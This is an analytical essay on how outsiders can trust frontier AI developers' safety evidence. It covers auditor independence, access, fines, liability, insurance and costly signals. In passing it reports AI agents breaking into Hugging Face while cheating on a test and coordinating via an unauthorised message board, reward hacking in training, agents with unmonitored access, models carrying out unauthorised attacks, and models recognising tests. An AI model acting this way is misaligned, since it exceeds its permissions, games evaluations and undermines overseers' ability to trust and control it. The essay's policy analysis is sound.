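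The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would introduce yearly compliance audits nationally. Neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other, though the developer could pay for the audit. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would also need an assessment by a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The bill has sponsors from both parties but was still before House committees in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that industry complained about the "aggressive auditing regime" in an earlier draft.

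According to AI Frontiers, Connecticut enacted a law in spring 2026 creating a pilot in which the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five verifiers. Their certification would help a company defend itself in court but would not fully protect it.

California's SB 813 became law, although AI Frontiers says it failed. The governor approved it on 9 September 2026 as Chapter 179 of that year's statutes, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, confirms the signing. The AI Frontiers essay describes a version that would have let developers earn a shield against lawsuits. The final law has no such shield and makes an audit relevant in court but not conclusive. It doesn't require any developer to have an audit, and the state has until January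 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify. According to CIO Dive, the governor also signed a bill that day to set up a state registry of AI auditors.

SB 813 lets an auditor accept market rates from the company it assesses, but not a fee that depends on the result. This prevents the crudest kind of capture, but the auditor may still hope to be rehired. Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from a developer and thinks a harsh report would lower its chance of renewal from 90% to 40%. The report would cost it $1 million in expected income next year, even though this year's fee is fixed. In Gujarat, random assignment and payment from the central pool removed that concern.

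An auditor may also have other business with the developer. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, an outside assessor that works inside the company. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for this work, and that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Anthropic has also discussed pilots with non-profits that would use their own funding, though Anthropic would still choose the evaluators.

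*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues, goes further than these laws on independence. It recommends disclosure of all financial ties, standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. It also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. The closest equivalent to Gujarat's scheme would be a levy that developers pay into a common pool.

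### Access and the right to publish

How hard it is to deceive an auditor depends largely on the auditor's access. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. Level 2, their near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and an assessment of the company as a whole. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the developer. Brundage and colleagues say that levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, so auditors today cannot rule out deception by a determined developer.

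Illinois's law requires a developer to give auditors everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it has published, according to WSGR Data Advisor. The developer must also post a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report, so it cannot simply withhold an unfavorable one.

The deepest access so far is voluntary. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed bringing outside evaluators into AI companies, and OpenAI promised something similar. The following month Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of its own risk-assessment teams. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague, except about customer data,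 legally privileged information and the architecture of its models.

Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, though it can require redactions in narrow categories that it defined beforehand. These redactions are informative, because readers know that something is missing and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redaction was justified. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic could therefore allow only their favourable findings to be published, just as a developer can choose which of its own test results to report.

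On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi approves of the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether the company's models could secretly work against its intentions and whether its safeguards would detect this. They will see selected models, training data and monitoring records, and can run their own tests.

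Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that her team cut a safety test short, but no document proves it and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and how this limits Apollo's conclusions.

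Employees must also feel free to talk to outside evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If so, evaluators now have a harder time learning things that aren't in the files.

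### What outsiders learned about the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. METR and Redwood Research both investigated. In its August report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

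Nobody could have learned this by testing OpenAI's public products, because counting the agents and judging their motives requires records of what they did and wrote. The investigation also gave readers an account of an embarrassing failure from someone other than the company responsible.

Outside investigators did not discover the failure. The attack took place on 11–13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July. The outside reports came out on 26 August. An investigator who comes in after a known incident can explain that incident but is unlikely to find others that nobody has noticed. A resident evaluator might find them if it can choose which records to read.

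The cause is harder to establish than the events. Tom's Guide notes that METR's proposed method for such investigations includes reading transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that may have encouraged the behaviour. An agent's messages may show what it was trying to do but not why training had made it willing to break into another company's systems.

### Who checks the auditor

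None of these laws or agreements is known to include anything like Gujarat's unannounced repeat checks. The closest proposal, from Brundage and colleagues, is for an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would be modelled on the body that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since 2002. California's agency must also write procedures for removing an auditor's designation, for example if the auditor's reports contain misrepresentations.

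The FRONTIER Act would put a verifier's licence at risk if a model it had approved turned out not to meet the required standard, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer then failed to carry out. This gives verifiers a good reason to report problems, but the threat is weak if failures are rare or take years to appear. Suppose a licence is worth $20 million in future business. If a lenient verdict has a 2% chance of being exposed by an accident, the verifier's expected loss from giving one is $400,000. If one audit in five were repeated, and the repeat always exposed leniency, the expected loss would be $4 million.

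Repeat checks might be easier for AI than for factories. A factory's emissions change from day to day, but a second team can run the same test on the same version of a model if the developer keeps that version and gives both teams equal access.

But even $4 million is small beside the $83 million a developer might gain from being believed. The developer could offset it with a large consulting contract for the auditor rather than a bribe. Gujarat's plants were small or medium-sized, and their audits cost no more than about $1,050 each, so the experiment doesn't show that a 20% chance of a repeat check would keep auditors honest when this much money is at stake. Frontier AI would probably need more frequent checks, larger losses for auditors that fail them, and a ban on auditors doing other business with the developer.

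### Hearing from an opponent

An auditor is supposed to be neutral, but courts often rely instead on two parties with opposing interests. Emons and Fluet's *Accuracy Versus Falsification Costs* compares hearing one such party with hearing both.

Suppose a court has to decide how much a supplier owes a customer in damages, and both know the true amount. The customer wants the award to be high and the supplier wants it to be low. Each can exaggerate, but the cost rises with the square of the exaggeration, because witnesses and documents become harder to find the further a story is from the truth. With amounts in millions of dollars, presenting evidence costs:

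c + 0.5 × (claimed amount − true amount)²

Here c is the fixed cost of taking part.

If the court hears only the customer, each extra dollar she claims raises the award by a dollar. She therefore exaggerates until claiming another dollar would cost her a dollar, which happens at $1 million above the truth. The exaggeration costs her $500,000 on top of c. The court expects it, subtracts $1 million and reaches the right figure. She can't gain by being honest, because the court would subtract $1 million anyway.

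If the court hears both and takes the average, an extra dollar claimed moves the award by only 50 cents. Each party then exaggerates by only $500,000, at a cost of $125,000. Together they spend $250,000 on exaggeration, half of what the customer spent alone, but each also pays the fixed cost c. So hearing both is cheaper if c is below $250,000.

The court reaches the correct award either way, so the benefit in this model is less waste, not greater accuracy. Emons and Fluet expect an extra benefit when the parties observe the facts imperfectly, since two such observations are more informative than one. They also suspect that hearing both parties becomes more attractive when the court does not know how easily each can falsify evidence. Someone reading an AI developer's report is closer to that position.

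The order of the hearings matters too. If the second party can see the first one's claim before responding, both can end up telling the truth, because the second would answer any exaggeration with an equal one in the opposite direction. But both could still end up exaggerating.

This suggests letting an opposing reviewer respond to a finished AI safety case. The reviewer's pay might depend on how many serious flaws it found, which would give it a reason to exaggerate the danger, just as the developer has a reason to play it down. Six people each spent a day a week for three months reviewing DeepMind's case, or about 78 working days in total, which would cost roughly $156,000 at an assumed $2,000 a day. By Emons and Fluet's arithmetic, such a reviewer would be worth hiring if, without one, the developer would spend more than about $312,000 making its evidence look better than it is.

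Access would be much harder to secure than the reviewer's time. In the model, both parties know the truth, but an outside reviewer of an AI system knows only what it can find out. A rival company would have the skill and motive to find flaws, but no developer would willingly let a rival read its training records. Without that access, a reviewer might exaggerate a harmless flaw and miss a dangerous one.

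### A few experts and a revocable invitation

Some security specialists doubt that six people can audit a frontier developer. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs points out that large banks, with which Anthropic compares its scheme, have teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. He expects the six researchers to miss things because their employee-level access covers so many documents. Others quoted in the article are more positive, including John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, who hopes the arrangement becomes standard.

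Finding a hundred qualified auditors outside the companies would be harder than paying them. At an assumed $500,000 each, they would cost $50 million a year, which a company of Anthropic's size could easily afford. The researchers in Gujarat could draw on 42 audit firms in the first year of their experiment, but METR is the only evaluator on Anthropic's top tier and is also one of OpenAI's four. Random assignment would not achieve much with a pool that small. Scarcity does give an evaluator some bargaining power, since a developer that drove METR away would struggle to find a replacement that readers trusted as much.

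Auditors also depend on the quality of the available tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative about untested settings. In the earlier example of half-hearted elicitation, an auditor that insisted on thorough testing would raise the likelihood ratio of a pass from 1.5 to 3. Even a fully independent auditor could not raise the ratio further without a better test.

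An audit also goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a developer changes its system. They recommend that each conclusion come with the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions change.

Finally, the deepest access depends on the developers' goodwill. In September, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies signed an accord at the White House that includes a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, but it is voluntary. Illinois's law will be compulsory from 2028, but it covers compliance and is not known to require a permanent team inside the company. If a developer expelled its evaluators after a critical report, readers could notice and draw their own conclusions, but letting a four-month agreement expire would attract much less attention.

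## Penalties, liability and insurance

An audit may catch misleading evidence before anyone relies on it. If it doesn't, later consequences can still make the evidence expensive. Let d be the probability that someone exposes a developer's misleading evidence, and let F be what exposure would cost the developer in fines, damages and lost business. The developer should add its average loss to what it spends on the evidence:

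c_U = cost of producing the evidence + d × F

A safe developer that reports accurately loses F only if a court or regulator penalises it by mistake. If this happens with probability e, the threat of a penalty adds e × F to c_S, and the cost difference grows by (d − e) × F.

In an earlier illustration, a favourable report cost a safe developer $50 million and an unsafe one $70 million, and both bought it because being believed was worth $83 million. Suppose exposure costs a developer $200 million, and the chance of exposure is 10% for an unsafe developer (d) and 1% for a safe one (e). The report's expected cost is then $52 million for the safe developer and $90 million for the unsafe one, so only the safe one buys it.

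### Proving that a developer misled people

Sanchirico doubts that punishment for lying can fully explain why evidence is reliable. To convict a witness of perjury, the state has to prove that she lied, which takes a second proceeding with its own evidence. Keeping that evidence reliable through the threat of punishment would take a third proceeding, and so on without end. The threat also seems weak in practice, because prosecutors rarely bring perjury charges, especially over civil cases. He cites an interview study in which one prosecutor described perjury as widespread in civil court.

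He accepts, however, that a second proceeding can make lying at the first one more expensive than telling the truth. A firm that lies to a review board may find it harder to defend itself later, when investigators examine its story in detail. The $140,000 that a non-compliant firm pays in his main example might include, for instance, $60,000 for the presentation itself and an average of $80,000 for the later proceeding. But this works only if evidence at the later proceeding also costs a lying firm more than an honest one.

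A developer can write "we found no dangerous capabilities" in a system card with almost no effort. In a later investigation, an honest developer could hand over its test records, while a dishonest one would have to forge them. If developers kept no records, investigators would have little to compare with the statement. Then d would be close to zero, and even a very large fine would deter hardly anyone.

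### What the laws punish

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a frontier developer must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large developer (one with more than $500 million in annual revenue) must also not mislead people about whether it follows its own safety framework. The first prohibition covers smaller developers too, but only large ones face a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. Only the state attorney general can sue for it.

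New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has almost identical prohibitions. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that rewrote it, caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. It gives private citizens no right to sue.

The European Union's AI Act allows much larger fines. Under its *Article 101*, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Grounds for a fine include giving the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information and refusing it access to a model it wants to evaluate.

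The laws treat false statements, omissions and honest mistakes differently.

| What the developer does | California and New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a false or misleading statement | Punishable if it concerns catastrophic risk or the developer's safety framework | Punishable if the developer misleads the Commission intentionally or negligently |
| Leaves out a bad result | Punishable if a required document had to include it, or if the omission makes a statement misleading | Punishable if the developer intentionally or negligently gives the Commission incomplete information |
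| Makes an honest mistake | Exempt if the statement was in good faith and reasonable | Exempt unless the developer was negligent |

Omissions are the hardest to punish. Both states require a large developer to summarise the catastrophic-risk assessments it carries out under its framework, along with their results, so leaving out a failed assessment would break the law. But the developer writes the framework, and the law does not require a summary to list every run. A developer that tried ten versions of a test and described only the best could claim to have complied, and the attorney general would have to argue that the summary was misleading. The original RAISE bill expressly prohibited knowing omissions, according to the *Guide to the RAISE Act*, but the current prohibition mentions only statements. In Europe, the Commission can demand the missing results, but it first has to suspect that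 they exist.

The exemptions for honest mistakes keep c_S low, since a careful developer can publish its findings without fearing a fine if they turn out to be wrong. But they may also reward a developer for testing too little, because a company that stopped its tests early might sincerely believe that its model was harmless. In California and New York, the exemption would protect that company only if its statement was also reasonable. To decide that, a court would need to know how much testing a reasonable developer does, and experts still disagree about this.

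Both states reduced their penalties before the laws took effect. California's amendments cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million and added the exemption for good-faith statements, according to a State Assembly analysis. New York cut its two maximums from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

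Other parts of SB 53 should make exposure more likely. Developers may not retaliate against employees who assess or manage serious safety risks and report violations to the attorney general. Large developers must also give these employees a way to raise concerns anonymously inside the company. A developer that redacts a published document must keep the full information for five years, so investigators can ask for it later. However, the amendments removed whistleblower protections for contractors, who may include people who test the models.

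### A percentage fine and a fixed fine

Suppose a developer with an annual turnover of $40 billion has a new model that it cannot honestly show to be safe. It can spend three months on further tests and repairs, or release the model now with misleading evidence. Assume a 10% chance that the authorities find out and impose the maximum European fine.

The fine would be 3% of $40 billion, or $1.2 billion. At a 10% chance of being fined, the expected fine is $120 million. The company sells $10 billion worth of services in three months. If the new model raised those sales by 10%, an early release would bring in an extra $1 billion, more than eight times the expected fine.

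With a fixed fine of $1 million, the expected fine is $100,000. The company makes that much in sales in about 80 seconds.

| | 3% of turnover | Fixed $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine | $1.2 billion | $1 million |
| Expected fine with a 10% chance of detection | $120 million | $100,000 |
| Increase in three months' sales that would match the expected fine | 1.2% | 0.001% |
| Chance of detection needed to outweigh $1 billion in extra sales | 83% | Even certain detection would not be enough |

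Extra sales also bring extra costs, but if half of the $1 billion went on computing and other expenses, the developer would still gain about four times the expected European fine. The fine could also be lower, because 3% is only the maximum and the Commission must keep its fines proportionate. California can fine a developer for each violation, but at a 10% chance of detection, expected fines would reach $1 billion only after 10,000 violations.

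A single fine would have to exceed $10 billion, a quarter of the company's turnover, to outweigh that $1 billion at the same chance of detection. Regulators might hesitate to impose such a fine, and a company facing it would have more reason to hide its misconduct. Better detection would partly avoid these problems. If the chance of detection rose from 10% to 50%, the expected penalty would be $600 million under the existing European maximum, but still only $500,000 under the fixed fine.

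Customers may punish a developer more severely than the state does. If exposure also drove away customers who accounted for 5% of a year's sales, it would add $2 billion to F and $200 million to the expected cost, whichever law applied. A company with few competitors might lose much less.

The White House accord of September 2026 relies entirely on this kind of pressure. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* describes a one-page document in which six companies agreed to set up internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the work. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the deal as "police yourselves". President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. The text leaves open whether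 its measures will become law.

A signatory that ignored the accord would therefore face no fine under it. But if it publicly claimed to have kept its promises, it might break California's rule against misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk. Any company can easily sign the accord, but a company that hasn't followed it takes some legal risk by making a detailed public claim that it has.

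### Promises to pay if harm occurs

Unlike fines for misleading evidence, which depend on what a developer said, liability depends on what happens afterwards. The law may require a developer to compensate people its system harms, or the developer may agree to do so by contract, for example by indemnifying its customers against certain losses.

Suppose a developer promises customers $1 billion if its system causes a specified kind of accident within a year. If the chance of an accident is 0.1% for a safe system and 5% for an unsafe one, the promise costs a safe developer $1 million on average and an unsafe one $50 million. If the promise persuades customers to pay a total of $20 million more, only the safe developer gains by making it. The promise takes almost no effort to write, so AI-assisted drafting does not make it weaker evidence of safety, though it might do so for a polished safety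 case.

Bauer (2026), in *Three Ceilings*, argues for this reason that liability promises become more important as AI makes expert documents cheap. The working paper concerns professional services such as legal advice, and its author runs a compliance firm. It identifies three limits on such promises. The client must be able to prove that the work failed, the provider must be able to pay, and a court must be willing to enforce the amount. Together they give this condition:

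client's loss ÷ chance of proving the failure ≤ the smaller of what the provider can pay and what a court will enforce

If bad advice would cost a client $1 million and the client could prove the failure 80% of the time, the provider would have to promise at least $1.25 million to compensate the client fully on average. If the chance of proof fell to 50%, the provider would have to promise at least $2 million. Bauer estimates that American courts will enforce a sum fixed in a contract only up to roughly the actual loss, so neither promise would work there. English courts might accept about three times the loss.

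The chance of proof may fall if the client checks the work with AI, because similar models tend to make the same mistakes and the client's model may miss an error that the provider's model made. Bauer cites research in which nine AI judges tended to give higher scores to models that resembled them (an average correlation of 0.84). A frontier developer that uses its own models to investigate an accident could have the same problem.

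Bauer applies the condition to six types of work in four legal systems, or 24 combinations. When professional insurance covers AI failures, the provider's ability to pay is the tighter of the two upper limits in 3 of the 24. Under the exclusions for generative AI that insurers introduced in January 2026, the number rises to 11. At a moderate level of shared error between models, the number of combinations in which liability promises still work falls from 12 to 4. Bauer did not estimate the inputs from data, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the exact numbers.

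The main limit on a provider's promises tends to be what courts will enforce in small contracts and how much money the provider has in large ones. The provider's money is likely to be the tighter limit for the worst accidents that frontier AI might cause.

### Harms that a developer cannot pay for

Suppose a developer could pay at most $130 billion, roughly what Anthropic held in cash and investments in mid-2026. If its system has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer expects to pay only $1.3 billion. A start-up with $1 billion would expect to pay $10 million for the same risk. A promise of unlimited compensation may therefore be least informative from a company with few assets.

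Nobody can sue after the most extreme disaster. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), an AXRP podcast interview, host Daniel Filan raises this as the obvious difficulty with relying on liability. Weil, a law professor, acknowledges that a developer who destroyed the world would also die, but notes that the developer would not count the deaths of eight billion other people as a personal loss.

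Weil has proposed that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. If experts estimated that one in every hundred accidents of a certain kind would become a $1 trillion catastrophe, a court could charge the developer $10 billion for each of the smaller ones. The developer would then pay for the risk before a catastrophe, after which courts might no longer function. But the experts' estimate would be very uncertain, and a dangerous system might cause a catastrophe without causing any smaller accidents first.

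A developer may not have to pay for a harm even when it can afford to. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* explains that under most American law, an injured person must show that the developer failed to take a well-established precaution that would have prevented the harm. A new industry has few such precautions. Strict liability, under which the developer pays whether or not it was careless, would remove this obstacle and make liability a more informative signal.

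Liability does not deter developers that wrongly believe their systems are safe, and neither does the price of a test. A developer that puts its chance of an accident at 0.1% when the true figure is 5% will readily make the $1 billion promise described earlier, though its customers will have some protection if an accident happens.

### Compulsory insurance

An insurer can partly correct this error because it makes its own estimate of the risk. If the insurer thinks the chance of an accident is 5%, it will charge at least $50 million for $1 billion of cover, however confident the developer is. The insurer also loses money if it judges the risk too low, which is why AI Frontiers prefers compulsory insurance to auditors that developers choose.

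In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, comments submitted to a state panel, Weil and Arnold (2025) argue that insurance alone will not make companies pay for the harm they cause others. A liability insurer pays what its customer owes, so if the law rarely makes a developer pay for harm, the insurer will expect to pay out little and will charge a low premium even for a dangerous system.

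The premium also has to reflect how careful each developer is. Trout (2024) proposes a mandatory AI Disaster Insurance Program for developers that train models above a certain size. They would pay a government agency a risk-based fee for each training run, and Trout recommends basing the fee on effective compute, a measure of the computing power behind a model. The fee could discourage very large training runs and raise money for safety research. But careful and careless developers would pay the same for equally large runs, so the fee would not help anyone tell them apart unless it also depended on their precautions.

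Developers could also raise the money before any accident. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds, which already cover risks such as hurricanes. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, where it serves as collateral, and the developer pays them regular interest. If a defined catastrophe occurs, the money goes towards the damage and the investors lose it. Regulators could require a minimum amount of cover as a condition of a licence, as they do for nuclear plants.

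For a $10 billion bond, investors who put the yearly chance of catastrophe at 1% would want at least $100 million a year for the risk, while those who put it at 5% would want at least $500 million. The interest rate would give outsiders a public estimate of the danger. The bond would pay out even if the developer went bankrupt, though only up to $10 billion and only for the catastrophes covered by its terms.

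Investors and insurers would have very little experience to base these prices on. If they had watched ten developers for ten years without a catastrophe, they could say with 95% confidence only that each developer's yearly chance of causing one was below about 3%. A fair price for $10 billion of cover could then be anywhere from almost nothing to $300 million a year. To narrow that range, they would have to rely on safety evaluations, most of which developers produce. An insurer that can insist on its own tests will probably learn more than one that reads a system card, but it has the same problem as any other tester if the model recognises the tests.

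Critics of stronger liability rules raise objections that would also apply to compulsory insurance. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) responds to one such critic, Kevin Frazier, who argues that different rules in each state would stifle innovation and disadvantage smaller developers. Frazier also considers it premature to rely on existing liability law while the norms of AI development are still forming.

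A fixed insurance requirement would burden smaller companies most. If every developer had to buy $10 billion of cover at a 1% premium, each would pay $100 million a year. That is about 0.1% of Anthropic's $81 billion run-rate, but 20% of the revenue of a company that sells $500 million a year. Scaling the required cover to the danger of each company's models would help, though a small company with a very dangerous model would still need a lot of cover.

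Private insurers may also refuse to sell this insurance. If the law still required it, even careful developers would have to stop work. The government could provide the insurance instead, but its officials would not lose their own money by charging too little, and they might face political pressure to keep premiums low. Outsiders could then learn less about a developer's safety from its premium.

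## Unfavourable findings and delayed releases

Fines, damages and insurance premiums make a false reassurance more expensive. A company that reports a dangerous capability or an embarrassing incident in its own system already risks losing customers and attracting regulators, so it usually has little reason to make up such a finding. American courts reason similarly when they admit some second-hand reports of statements that were against the speaker's own interest.

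### How much an admission is worth

Suppose 100 developers have dangerous systems and 100 have safe ones. Of the developers with dangerous systems, 40 admit it and 60 claim their systems are safe. Of the developers with safe systems, 99 say so and one claims its system is dangerous. Only one of the 41 systems reported as dangerous is safe, so such a report lowers a reader's confidence that a system is safe from 50% to about 2%. A report that a system is safe raises that confidence only to about 62%, because 99 of the 159 systems reported as safe really are.

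The admission is worth less if more developers with nothing to admit would make it.

| Developers with harmless systems that claim danger | Likelihood ratio of the claim | Reader's confidence that the system is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.025 | 2% |
| 10 in 100 | 0.25 | 20% |
| 40 in 100 | 1 | 50% |

The admission could be worded identically in all three rows, so a reader choosing between them has to ask what a developer would gain by claiming that a harmless system is dangerous.

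A developer would gain very little from some claims. According to the newsletter The Signal (2026), Anthropic disclosed that more than 10% of its production training environments had been flagged for misconfiguration or reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task as intended. Zvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's August risk report listed an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. Both admissions make the company look less competent without making its models look more powerful.

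A developer may also admit an incident because it expects a leak. Suppose it would lose $100 million by admitting the incident, $250 million if it hid the incident and someone else revealed it, and nothing if the incident stayed secret. Admitting it is then the better choice if the chance of a leak is above 40%, even if the developer places no value on honesty. The admission is still good evidence that the incident happened, but weak evidence that the developer would admit something nobody else could discover. Hugging Face had already disclosed the July attack when OpenAI traced it to its own agents. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Any of those organisations could have made its own case public.

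### Warnings as promotion

Customers who learn that a model can break into well-defended computers also learn that it is very good with software. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that alarming capability results suit developers, who can promote them through their system cards and by choosing which testers get access. He thinks even signs of scheming help OpenAI, because they support its claim to be on the way to human-level AI.

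Claude Mythos Preview is an obvious case for this reading. *The Deferral Trap* describes how Anthropic published a 244-page system card for the model in April 2026 while declining to release the model to the public. Anthropic said that Mythos had found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities, and offered it to roughly 50 vetted partners, according to The Next Web. A company that wanted to impress governments and large customers might have done much the same. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* recalls a precedent from 2019, when OpenAI called its GPT-2 model too dangerous to release in full, then released it in stages over the rest of the year.

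Warnings can also support rules that burden rivals. Howard argues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that strict licensing of AI models would concentrate power, which gives companies that expect to get a licence a reason to stress the danger. But a company can benefit from a rule and still be right about the risk. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, quoted in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, notes that firms may support common rules because they reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with rivals. A call for regulation is therefore weak evidence either way, unless the proposed rule would burden the company more than its competitors.

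The best reply to the sceptics is that outsiders can check some warnings. The owner of a program can confirm that a reported flaw exists, so owners would soon expose a developer that invented thousands. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, which sells no models, found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. Exaggerating danger is also risky for a developer, because a government may restrict its model. The US government ordered restrictions on Claude Fable 5 within days of its public release in June, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, and whatever its reasons, it could do so again.

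These replies work better for specific findings than for general alarm, and they don't address Leicht's other complaint. He argues that people will learn to ignore worrying results if developers keep publishing them and releasing the models anyway. According to Tech Policy Press, Google reported in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, which it had already released, had crossed Google's early-warning threshold for cyberattacks. Readers can't tell how seriously a developer takes such a warning if it does nothing differently in response, even though an early warning doesn't necessarily mean that a release is unsafe.

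### Who finds it worthwhile to wait

Delaying a release seems more convincing than a warning because it costs money, but as with any signal, the cost is informative only if it differs between developers. Suppose a month's delay costs $83 million in sales, as in the earlier illustration, and gives the developer time to prevent an accident that would cause $1 billion of damage.

| Developer | Chance of an accident, in its own view | Expected damage it takes into account | Net cost of waiting |
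|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.1% | $1 million | $82 million |
| Worried, but counts only the 30% it would have to pay | 10% | $30 million | $53 million |
| Worried, and counts all the damage | 10% | $100 million | −$17 million |

A developer gains by delaying a release only if it thinks the model is risky and gives enough weight to the harm to act on it. A delay is therefore evidence that the developer acts responsibly, but also that the model may be unsafe.

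A delay is weaker evidence if it also gives the developer a reputation for care. If that reputation is worth $60 million, the developer that ignores most of the damage will wait too. If it is worth $90 million, all three developers will wait, and a reader learns nothing from the delay.

Developers have other reasons to wait. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that a firm may delay to learn from its rivals' experiments at no cost. A developer may also be unsure whether its model is safe. Hvylya, citing a TIME investigation, reports that Anthropic held back Claude 3.7 Sonnet for ten days in February 2025 after a trial suggested it could help terrorists make biological weapons. After hours of analysis, Anthropic's testers still did not know whether the model was safe.

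A developer that delays a release also gives up less than it seems to if it keeps using the model internally. According to Zvi, Anthropic's August risk report described a model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 that the company intended only for internal use. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that delaying public release may come too late to prevent the worst outcomes, because a misaligned AI automating research inside the company could already shape its successors.

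### The CSET study

*Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied the idea of costly signals to AI. It defines them as statements or actions for which the sender will suffer a political, reputational or financial loss if it backs down or breaks its word. The study describes four mechanisms, and the last column of the table below applies the cost-difference test to each.

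| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Example from the study | When it would distinguish a careful developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | When it breaks a public commitment | A promise to test models | Others can see the breach and punish it |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Large investments in testing facilities | A careless developer gains less from the investment |
| Installment costs | In the future | Continuing verification of AI systems | Keeping it up costs a careless developer more |
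| Reducible costs | At the start, with some chance of recovering the money | More interpretable models | A careful developer recovers more |

The study's section on private companies contrasts OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 with Anthropic's decision to hold back its first Claude chatbot until another company had released a similarly capable product. It describes the delay as an installment cost that made Anthropic's commitment to safety more credible, because Anthropic gave up possible future revenue. Under the cost-difference test, that conclusion also requires that the same delay would have cost a less careful company more. A company with a weaker product, or too little computing power to serve many customers, might have lost little revenue by waiting.

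CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* cautions that not all signals are intentional and that companies may see the costs differently from governments. Praise for a rival's restraint can also have commercial and political consequences. Axios (2023) noted reports that the study, co-written by OpenAI board member Helen Toner, was one source of tension between the board and Sam Altman before the board briefly removed him.

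### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

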